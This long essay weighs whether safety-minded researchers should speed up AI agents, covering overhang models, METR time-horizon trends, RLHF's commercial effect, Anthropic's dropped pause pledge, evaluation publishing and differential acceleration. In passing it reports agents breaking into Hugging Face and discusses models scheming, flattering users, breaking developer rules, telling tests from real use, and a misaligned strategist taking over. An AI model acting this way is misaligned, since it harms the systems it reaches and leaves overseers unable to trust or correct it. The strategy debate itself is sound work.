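The OpenAI commenter wondered whether the claim about compounding might hold if growth were faster than exponential. On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and growth would become infinite on a fixed date. A 10% gain then divides the time left by 1.1, which saves 11 months if it comes ten years before that date but only 33 days if it comes one year before. Early gains therefore bring the date forward more than late ones, as Conjecture feared. But the shift doesn't grow afterwards. Every later threshold arrives the same 11 months sooner, which is the time the field would have needed to make the early gain by itself.

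The shift grows only if the gain also raises the growth rate, such as by attracting investment. If it permanently cuts the doubling time from 3.6 to 3.5 months, ten doublings take one month less and 20 take two months less. The shift shrinks only if something else sets the pace of progress, as Christiano believed chips and training would.

AI Impacts, a research group, considered two models of progress. In the first, the underlying trend depends only on the date, so a period of slower progress follows an early leap and c is close to 1. In the second, advances come at random and their gains last, so c is close to 0. A commenter from the group reported that, in records of AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. This is weak evidence against Christiano's view, because the group had a small dataset and did no rigorous statistics.

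### The pace since 2023

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes 50% of the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated how fast this horizon had been doubling up to August 2025. The latest figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

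| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Estimate of November 2026 | about 110 days | 10-fold |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because METR has changed its tasks. When it revised them in January 2026, METR (2026) noted that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, and that it had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest. But other measures also show progress speeding up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the growth rate of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, nearly doubled in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up in three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models.

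*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so fast. Growth was still about tenfold a year in November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

Forecasts based on the older trend looked low within weeks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She withdrew this guess as much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The best public models reached 27 hours in November, but on a new, harder set of tasks, so it is hard to judge how accurate the January guess was.

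The closest thing to evidence of a slowdown comes from inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with what OpenAI and Google reported about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is a good reason not to read METR's hours literally as hours of office work. But the OpenAI trend covers only four months, and it is measured against a forecast rather than against OpenAI's own earlier progress.

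### The overhang that did build up

An overhang does seem to have built up after 2023, but in pre-training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text immediately after pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that this ability improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from post-training, including the training that made its models better agents. Prediction began to improve rapidly only after that, in February 2026 according to Cotra and Denain.

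A LessWrong user, gw (2026), offered a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years while its research continued and its supply of chips grew. In about March 2026, it fixed the problems, applied two years of research at once and then trained several larger models in quick succession. gw didn't claim to know this, but thought other explanations should have to be more convincing. The explanation fits a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from that month as two years of research coming to fruition together.

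If gw is right, the reverse of Christiano's scenario happened. He feared that agents would stagnate while models grew, but agents advanced while pre-training stagnated, and the stored-up improvements then arrived within months. The mechanism he described therefore looks real, but his remedy looks weaker, because years of rapid work on agents didn't prevent a sudden jump, and OpenAI already had well-developed methods for turning the better models into agents when it came.

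The size of the jump is less certain. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small sample. Prediction also isn't the same as ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's equivalent curve and stressed that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of ability show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing at greater length.

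Pachocki published the record to support a proposal that companies agree on limits to perplexity and cross each one only when they can better understand and monitor their models. That would deliberately create an overhang. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and that a company that broke the limit or waited until it ended could catch up very quickly. They still support the proposal, arguing that nearly every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, and that this makes a slowdown harmful only if the later rush does more harm than the extra serial time does good.

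This is Christiano's formula with the signs reversed. A delay of one day gains a day now and loses c days later, so its value is 1 − cv, which is also zero on his guesses. People who cite overhangs therefore need estimates of c and v, whether they are arguing against a pause or for speeding up. Larsen and colleagues add that the rush may never come, because companies could keep the limits or lift them gradually. The group also proposes restricting research on training methods so that a smaller overhang builds up.

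### Comparing with a path nobody took

Christiano claimed that early work on agents would make later progress slower than it would otherwise have been. Progress has been faster since 2023, but that doesn't refute him, because it might have been faster still without the early work.

Suppose time horizons grow tenfold in one year because of a burst of reinforcement learning, and threefold in the next, for a total of 30-fold. If companies would otherwise have made the same push a year later, the total would still have been 30-fold, so the early push makes no difference by the end of the second year. If they would never have made it, time horizons would have grown threefold in each year, or ninefold in total, and the whole gain is permanent. The first case has a c of 1 and the second a c of 0, but the observed growth is the same in both. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* concludes that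 if the boost from reinforcement learning runs out, it will have moved the long-term trend forward once, by less than a year. Even that outcome wouldn't show what companies would have done otherwise.

The best available comparison is between OpenAI and Anthropic. In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observed that progress at OpenAI became about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic had a similar speed-up only in late 2025 and then caught up. Both companies may have sped up because they expanded reinforcement learning in the same way, but at different times. If so, Anthropic lost little by starting late, as we would expect if c is high. But Anthropic could see from OpenAI's results that the method worked, and no company would have had such an example if all of them had waited.

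A competing explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that AI was accelerating the company's own research, which would make c look much worse. METR examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't easily decide between this explanation and nostalgebraist's.

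If METR is right, better agents now make later progress faster. With c at −0.2 and v still at 2, each day of speed-up has a net value of −1.4 days, which is worse than if no time were regained later. Even without this feedback, Christiano's own constraint counts against speeding up agents, because his positive c depended on agents being neglected, and by late 2026 they were among the most heavily funded parts of AI. The overhang argument may still apply to other work that companies are ignoring.

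## Would agents advance just as fast without safety-focused developers?

So much money now goes into agents that a single safety researcher may hardly affect how fast they improve. If she declines to build a better memory for a programming agent, an engineer at another company will probably build one within weeks. People use this replaceability argument to defend publishing a technique, taking a job at an AI company, and even founding one.

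On this view, a piece of work mostly changes a date. Suppose somebody else would do it D days later, and each day of having it early does b of good and h of harm. The effect of going first is roughly

D × (b − h) + q,

where q is the lasting value of whatever she does differently from the person who would have replaced her.

If b is 1, h is 3 and q is 0 (invented values), the effect is −400 when the replacement is 200 days away and −4 when it is two days away. A shorter wait reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it. In *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Conjecture listed replaceability among the arguments for advancing capabilities. Shah made the same point in the comments, replying that replaceability only shows the damage is small and that nobody could reasonably use it to recommend pure capability work.

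The argument also reduces the benefits. A researcher who says that a rival would have built the same agent next month can claim credit for only a month of what safety researchers learn from it. To show that her work does good, she needs to show either that b exceeds h, which the overhang argument was meant to establish, or that q is large enough to matter.

### Four weeks or four months?

The most detailed dispute about replaceability concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second one rates highly. Christiano, Dario Amodei (now Anthropic's chief executive) and others published an early version in 2017, testing it on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November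 2022.

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't get far with harder alignment problems until simple solutions are working, and that commercial developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to them. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent, which at 0.3% would be a little more than three days over three years.

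Habryka thought RLHF explained most of ChatGPT's success and compared the chatbot's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. After some confusion about what counted as AI investment, the two of them quantified their disagreement.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Why ChatGPT took off | It was built for conversation and easy to try, and people had overlooked the progress since GPT-3 | Mostly RLHF |
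| Could developers have managed without RLHF? | Yes, by training on examples of good dialogue | Not nearly as well, because they would have had less control over what the chatbot said |
| How much sooner AGI will arrive because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about the added investment than about the number of weeks of acceleration. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total investment by 2–5%. Habryka's estimate was higher because he thought this money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending, and that ChatGPT might have set off a serious race between Google and Microsoft.

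The evidence about RLHF itself was messy. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 learned from outputs that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 added reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen head-to-head tests in which the second model was better by a real but modest amount. But the two may also have learned from different data, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference. Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Gwern guessed had been through no RLHF. Sydney behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable. One commenter answered that Microsoft had trained it poorly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

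Another commenter suggested that RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but much more to prevent terrible ones. That would fit most of the evidence. Companies decide whether to release a chatbot partly on how bad its worst answers are, so a modest technical gain could have removed a large commercial obstacle. If so, RLHF sped up AI by making models better behaved, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep safety work separate from commercial progress.

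Christiano also conceded that he had expected more ambitious safety methods to start working with fairly small models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100 in size. Researchers could therefore have waited for companies to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He still thought the early work had been worthwhile, but his mistake weakens the case for doing it early.

### Who would have done it instead?

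One commenter told Christiano that his work on RLHF must have been neutral if others would have developed it anyway. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that by the same reasoning, scaling up language models would also be neutral.

Conjecture doubted that the others would have come along so soon. It argued that markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the cutting edge and few companies pressed them for products. The journalist Karen Hao's reporting on OpenAI supports this for that period. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, but its head of research, Jeff Dean, couldn't get the company to pool its computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed its leaders. Meta's leaders weren't interested either. Without OpenAI, large chatbots might have arrived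 years later.

The people likely to replace a safety researcher may also hear the same arguments. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as someone who would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and would probably have stayed away from RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. A safety researcher who calculates D should therefore ask what would happen if everyone who shares her worries also declined to do the work.

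Even then, the delay might be modest. A LessWrong commenter guessed that if the most worried fifth of capability researchers all left to work on alignment, AI would advance 5–10% more slowly. The guess is reasonable. If research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, losing a fifth of them cuts it by about 11%, and if research drives half of progress and computing power the other half, the overall slowdown is about 5%. The commenter thought this was a bad trade because the people who stayed would be those least inclined to take alignment seriously.

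By Conjecture's standard, the market for agents in 2026 is much more efficient than the market for chatbots was in 2020, so D is probably short for an ordinary improvement to an agent. D is longer for work that companies neglect, such as making an agent's reasoning easier to follow. Companies compete much more over how many bugs an agent can fix.

Jobs differ in the same way. If a safety-focused engineer turns down a job speeding up training, the company hires the next candidate and little changes. Other jobs leave more room for q. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith, who had put the risk of an AI catastrophe above 10%, said he was joining the company to help design Claude's character. His choices there could affect what the model tries to do, and another person might choose differently. But an agent with a dependable character is also easier to sell, so the lesson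 of RLHF applies too.

### What a safety-minded company is meant to change

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and said they would put safety first. They had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, so critics hold them partly responsible for the race they now warn about. According to Hao, Amodei had argued that OpenAI should scale up its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. OpenAI then offered GPT-3 to outside developers within months. Amodei had not intended this, and his influence over how fast the company built the model did not extend to what the company did with it.

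*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes the general case for working at the frontier. It argues that when many companies can build powerful AI, the danger depends heavily on how carefully they train and test a model and whether they will hold it back. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) reports that Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the frontier raises the standard for everyone else.

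Such a company also lets its staff study the strongest models. For example, Anthropic's study of how cheating on tests can turn into wider misbehaviour used tasks from the company's own training, while outsiders who tried to repeat it had to build substitutes. Outsiders sometimes get access too. OpenAI let METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and AISI tested Astra. Both needed the company's permission, so these cases are a good argument for a legal right of access and a weaker one for founding another company.

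Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement of strategy from March 2023, the company explained that it generally kept capability research private because it didn't want to speed up progress. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Anthropic's decision not to release Claude delayed the chatbot boom by about half a year at most, and OpenAI got the customers. The argument that other developers would soon make the same advances can therefore make caution look pointless, just as it can make acceleration look harmless.

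Anthropic then began releasing Claude, on the grounds that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. In October 2024 it became the first leading developer to offer a model that could operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Selling an agent can show competitors that such agents are possible, even if the company keeps its research papers private.

### A promise to stop

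In its responsible scaling policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to go beyond certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards. Amodei hoped this would push competitors to make similar promises and eventually lead to regulation. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, summarised the pledge in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* as meaning that if the company believed its systems had outgrown its ability to control them, it "would stop building them".

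OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months, which is probably the best evidence that a race to the top can happen. Christiano supported such policies but warned that companies were unlikely to adopt them universally, and that the policies could not replace regulation.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The reasoning was probably that if competitors would build an equally dangerous model a few weeks later, pausing would delay the danger only by those weeks, and the company would lose its place at the frontier. But a company that pauses only when its rivals do lets the least careful of them set its standard, which is the opposite of what a race to the top requires. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist,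 argued that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" and that its policies had never adequately addressed harm from existing products.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought Anthropic's staff understood the dangers well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible. Any company can believe this about its competitors. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. Each new company added a competitor, making it more likely that somebody else would do the work anyway.

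The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' other complaints, including the February change and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The signatories include Soares, Conjecture's co-founder Connor Leahy, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF with Christiano at OpenAI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed.

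People with such different aims can hardly agree on what Anthropic should have done instead, so the list of names is weak evidence about whether the world would be safer without the company. The complaint about the pause is accurate, though. Anthropic's best defence against the charge of racing is that the race would go on without it. Again, that makes the company's effect smaller but doesn't show that the effect is good.

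The share sale may matter more than the statement. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised over $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Investors who paid that price will want growth and are unlikely to welcome a safer design that makes Claude noticeably worse at its work.

### A say in the rules

Companies that would not pause alone might still pause if all of them had to. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes how each company gains by racing even if all would prefer to slow down together. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Of the first 1,134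 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, and both companies' most senior scientists signed.

A government can't easily dismiss such a request as coming from people who don't understand the technology. This is an advantage of having worried people inside the industry, and many of them were at companies other than Anthropic. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's example influenced its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also began talking about pacing AI development that month, but he had just had to pause his company's training because its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

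Anthropic's influence on legislation looks more doubtful. In October 2026, journalists obtained a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) describes how a company long seen as promoting safety now had to defend itself. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft turned published proposals into legal language and left out some things the company would ultimately like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that lawmakers treat such a draft as the company's request, so a weak one sets a low starting point for bargaining.

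His objection is convincing, because a bill from the company with the strongest reputation for safety makes anything stricter look extreme. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that when Amodei wrote to Congress with proposals again, they were poorly received outside Anthropic. The company can clearly get lawmakers to read its ideas, but it has had less success persuading others that those ideas serve anyone but itself.

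### Has anyone paid for readable reasoning?

The most useful evidence for the debate about agents would be a case in which a developer made its models measurably less capable to keep their reasoning readable, and competitors then did the same. No such case appears to be public.

The closest example is OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI said it had limited the model's recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more work without writing it out, to keep the reasoning legible. If so, it presumably gave up some savings. But OpenAI had also just become the first leading developer reported to use the technique in a major model, and competitors are more likely to copy the technique than the limit.

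Claude may be an example of better practice, because its reasoning stayed readable in Jose's study, while other models' reasoning often did not. So a company can train a competitive model whose reasoning people can still follow. Nobody has shown that Anthropic made Claude weaker to keep its reasoning readable, or that other developers changed their training in response.

Safety practices that demand less of developers have spread more easily. Several developers try not to reward or penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and in 2025 researchers from competing companies jointly argued for protecting that reasoning. Anthropic released figures on how well its models predict text after OpenAI did the same. OpenAI has the weaker reputation for safety, which suggests that a useful norm can start at any large developer with enough worried staff.

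The missing evidence shouldn't count too heavily against the companies, because they rarely announce the designs they reject. An engineer may have talked her colleagues out of an architecture with unreadable reasoning without anyone outside the company hearing about it. But a company that asks for trust because of such decisions could publish a few of them and explain what it gave up.

### Who should have to prove their case?

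Conjecture wanted safety researchers to demand overwhelming evidence before working on capabilities. Its first reason was that investors, journals and the press reward new capabilities, so people will find arguments for building them faster than arguments for caution, whichever side is right. It compared such arguments to a clever argument for stealing, which sensible people distrust partly because the thief stands to gain.

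Its other reason was that any group can act alone. Suppose 20 groups each consider releasing a technique that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Even if every group is fairly careful, the most optimistic one decides for all of them whether a technique is released. How much this matters depends on how soon someone else would have released it. If a company would have done so a week later, a mistaken release makes the technique available only a week early, but if nobody else was close to the idea, it could be available years early.

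Shah replied that Conjecture had misjudged the incentives of the people it was addressing. At DeepMind and at CHAI, an academic research centre, he had seen little of the incentives it described. He thought many alignment researchers were more affected by discomfort at contributing to a catastrophe, peer pressure to avoid capability work, and a preference for mathematical puzzles over engineering. The only published arguments he found that advancing capabilities could help safety were a short comment of his own, a few paragraphs by Christiano and a short post by someone else. Conjecture answered that alignment researchers are part of the wider world too, and that many of them work at AI companies and care about status there.

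Shah's description still fits someone at a university or a small nonprofit, who could lose friends by helping to build a stronger agent, but it fits an Anthropic employee with shares in a $1.5 trillion company much less well. It therefore seems fairer to base the standard of proof on what a person stands to gain than to hold everyone who cares about safety to the same standard.

Shah disliked talk of burdens of proof in general, and wanted Conjecture to write down a model and put numbers in it. Such a model helps with D, which people can roughly check against the dates when competitors release similar products. It helps less with q, because nobody can inspect the agent that a less careful developer would have built. An employee with a large financial stake can easily persuade herself that her version is better.

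## Can researchers advance or publish only what helps safety?

A safety researcher who can't show that her version of an agent would be better than a rival's might look for narrower work. She could measure agents without trying to improve them, or improve only the abilities that safety research needs. Either can have a capability externality, which is a gain in general AI ability from work done for safety. For instance, developers can use a test that shows where their agents fail to work out what to fix.

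### Publishing what agents can do

In his 2023 post, Christiano mainly defended publication. He wanted researchers to release their tests, the results, and descriptions of agents' strengths and weaknesses. He also favoured publishing small improvements to an agent's design when a result made little sense without them.

Christiano's main reason was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company deciding how well to guard a model against theft has to estimate what a thief could do with it. Even a careful company could fail if it wrongly believed its model couldn't tell a test from real use. He also expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities. He guessed that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

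Publication can speed up AI by showing investors that they have underestimated it, or by giving researchers better ideas. Christiano expected both effects to be fairly small. The people most eager to build stronger AI were already short of chips and trained staff, so extra enthusiasm would add little. They also worked with the models every day, so they had less to learn from a published test than officials and scientists in other fields did. He thought recent progress had come from larger scale and more efficient training, which didn't depend on detailed knowledge of what models could do.

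He made a "wild guess" that the benefits were 5 to 10 times the cost of acceleration. That leaves a lot of room for error, but nearly all of the benefit depends on somebody acting on the information. Suppose the guess takes action for granted and the real chance of it is *a*. Publication is then worthwhile only if

a × (5 to 10) > 1,

so *a* has to be above 10–20%.

People can accept this argument and still reject Christiano's view of agents. One commenter was much less sure than Christiano that faster progress on agents would be harmless, but agreed with him about publication. Christiano replied that either reason was enough. Habryka also leaned towards publication but rejected Christiano's case for agents.

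The same commenter worried that companies would compete for the best score on ARC Evals' tests, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task without naming the model. The team answered that its first report gave only the number of agents that had completed each task, which also made models hard to compare. METR, as the team is now called, has since dropped this precaution and publishes a separate time horizon for each model, so companies can see how they compare with their rivals. Nobody appears to have measured whether this makes them work faster, and they have strong commercial reasons to improve their agents anyway.

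### Thirty answers to a funder

In *Two New Requests for Proposals*, Cotra (2023) invited researchers to study what language models could do in the real world. She worked at the time for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. One request was for benchmarks that test agents on difficult, realistic tasks, and the other for broader studies and forecasts. Cotra expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought the benefits would outweigh the harm.

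Cotra knew that the most optimistic group can end up making this kind of judgement for everyone, as in Conjecture's example of the 20 groups. So she asked for the views of 47 fairly senior people who had worked full time on catastrophic AI risk for several years. They included academics, company staff, policy specialists and people from Soares's institute. Her *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (2023) gives the answers of the 30 who replied.

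| View of the two requests | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply were against the idea, 25 of the 47 would still be in favour. But Cotra chose the 47 herself, told them her own opinion, and asked them to ignore what else the money could do. One of the 30 who replied was Christiano, her husband, so the survey isn't a fully independent check on his argument. The respondents' first instincts were also more mixed than their considered views, as 16 liked the idea immediately and 11 felt torn.

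Soares answered "No idea". He thought tests might miss the real dangers or give a false sense of security. He also saw no "workable plan for reacting to the realization that dangerous capabilities are upon us". He would have preferred immediate hard limits on AI, and could imagine tests helping to set and enforce them.

Habryka leaned positive, depending on what the grants paid for. He thought that spending $5 million to train frontier models on a large variety of games would be bad, but that training runs under about $1 million were probably fine.

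Measuring agents is hard to separate from building them, because a benchmark for agents has to be run on a good agent. In a forum post carried by the podcast The Nonlinear Library, a critic later complained that the grants had also paid for building agents. The critic pointed to a group whose flagship project was OpenDevin, an open-source agent that does software tasks from start to finish. The funder had foreseen this. In a webinar for applicants, Max Nadeau said that some effort would go into building capable agents but that he expected most of it to go into measurement. That is a reasonable way to run a grant programme, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a widely used agent has the same effect on the field whether building it took a tenth of the grant or half.

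### What people did with the results

METR's publications have had several uses since 2023. Cotra used METR's time horizons to make a forecast and then to see that the forecast was too low. Outsiders learned from the publications why agents had attacked Hugging Face and how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

It is less clear whether such information changes what companies build. Cotra hoped measurements would support rules that require stronger precautions as models' abilities grow. Several companies adopted such policies, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own once keeping it looked likely to hurt the company. Soares's doubt that anyone would act has therefore held up fairly well. But without published figures, no one could discuss OpenAI's proposal to limit how well models predict text.

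People can also use published weaknesses to decide what to improve. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) cite a report from early 2026 in which METR found that agents had significantly worse judgement than human experts. They want to correct that weakness because they think it holds back safety research. A company that wants agents to do its AI research could read the same report and decide to correct the weakness too.

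### Bringing safety research forward

Differential acceleration means advancing the abilities that help safety faster than those that add to risk. Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue for a version of it in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). They expect people will eventually have to leave most AI research, including safety research and strategy, to AI systems, because human work will be too slow to compete. They would much rather have more time first, but if there is none, they think it is safest to hand the work to models only slightly above the minimum ability needed, since stronger models are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme.

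The plan fails if models become dangerous before they can do the safety work. Companies have good reasons to train models in programming and AI research, where they can check results quickly. They have less reason to teach models to weigh vague arguments or choose a strategy when no feedback will arrive in time. Cooper and colleagues call this ability conceptual reasoning. Cooper adds that safety researchers have to reason about systems more capable than any person, without precedent, and may have to get some things right the first time.

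Greenblatt and Stastny would train this ability deliberately. Forecasting questions and games with a lot of uncertainty both require judgement, and a computer can score them. Developers could also collect work from human experts and run experiments to find which kinds of training improve judgement on other tasks. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest testing models on unpublished research from safety groups, which the models can't recall from training.

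They think the models need judgement only as good as that of Shah or Soares, not superhuman wisdom, even though these researchers disagree with each other a great deal. They also make the large assumption that someone has dealt with scheming separately, and they accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, suggests a different use for better judgement. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, he imagines AI systems good enough at strategy to recognise that rapid self-improvement is too dangerous, which then help people arrange a pause. He had previously hoped to make models better at philosophy so that they could help align their successors, but came to think this might be too hard. Strategy is a clearer target and builds on ordinary planning skills, which are easier to train.

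In Dai's plan, the AI advises and persuades people. He doesn't want it to decide on its own to refuse to work on AI, partly because a company could treat refusal as a fault and train it away. The plan also requires models with nearly human ability to be aligned already, because a better grasp of strategy would make a misaligned model better at taking over.

Several readers doubted that a lack of advice was the problem. One pointed out that many people already understand the danger but can't coordinate the world. Another feared that companies' training would bias their models against accurate assessments of risk. A third thought rival organisations would follow an AI's advice only if they could all verify how it reached its conclusions. That would take readable reasoning as well as good strategy, but the reasoning of the strongest models is becoming less informative.

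### How much leakage is too much?

Suppose a project brings forward by *s* months the date when AI can do useful safety research, and by *d* months the date when AI becomes dangerous. Between those two dates, people with AI help get through *k* times as much safety work in a month as they would without it. The project changes the total amount of safety work, measured in months of unaided work, by

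k(s − d) − s.

The period with AI help gets longer by s − d months, and *s* months of unaided work disappear. If *s* is 6, *d* is 1 and *k* is 10, the project adds 44 months of work. If *k* is 1, it loses one month. The total rises whenever

d/s < 1 − 1/k.

With a *k* of 10, the project is worthwhile if it speeds up danger less than 90% as much as it speeds up safety research. With a *k* of 2, the limit falls to 50%. With a *k* of 1, the project does harm if it speeds up danger at all.

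A critic on LessWrong argued in 2026 that differential acceleration is a bad bet, though not certain to be harmful. Part of the argument is that *d* will be large, because the same weaknesses hold back both AI research and alignment research, including poor judgement about evidence and unreliable work on questions without checkable answers. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* reaches a similar view from a different starting point. If the most likely route to disaster is AI work that looks good but isn't, then capability and alignment researchers want much the same improvement.

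The critic also expects methods to spread, as chain of thought did. A technique that made models better at philosophy might work just as well for inventing new training methods, and a company might be able to reproduce it from even a vague description.

AI hardly speeds up some kinds of work, so their *k* is close to 1. The critic doubted that the AI available six months later would make it much easier to get a bill through Congress, but thought it would help AI companies a lot. Soares's serial research problems also have a *k* close to 1, unless AI can shorten the years of thought they need.

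Finally, the critic argues that trust is scarcer than skill. Models still flatter their users and depart from their developers' rules, and the most important alignment research is very hard to check. Skill will probably improve anyway as models do. The critic would therefore rather work on trust, for instance by making models less likely to notice when they are being tested.

*Diagram early handoff improve conceptual reasoning*, a sympathetic summary of Greenblatt and Stastny's case, suggests that AI could do conceptual work 100 to 500 times as fast as people if nobody had to check it, but perhaps only 10 times as fast with careful oversight. Even a *k* of 10 leaves room for a lot of leakage, so the strategy needn't be ruled out just because AI can't be trusted to work unchecked. But the formula assumes that the work is sound, and if a scheming model did it, the extra months could be worse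 than useless.

The summary also lists ways the plan could fail. Companies might never hand over safety research, in which case better reasoning would mostly make a scheming model more dangerous. A company's leaders might also use a brilliant AI strategist to seize power, and oversight wouldn't stop them because they would control it.

### Does philosophy help AI research?

A commenter who had worked on a decision theory dataset replied in detail to the critic. On trust, the commenter argued that current models are aligned enough for extra skill to be useful. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is much more helpful than Opus 4.1 for alignment experiments.

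Most of the reply was about leakage. In mathematics and programming, a developer can generate an enormous number of attempts and reward the rare one that works. This doesn't work in philosophy, because nobody can reliably pick out the best answer among a billion, so developers have to use weaker methods, such as having another model grade the answers. The commenter argued that improving these weaker methods would do little for AI research, where developers can already use the stronger one.

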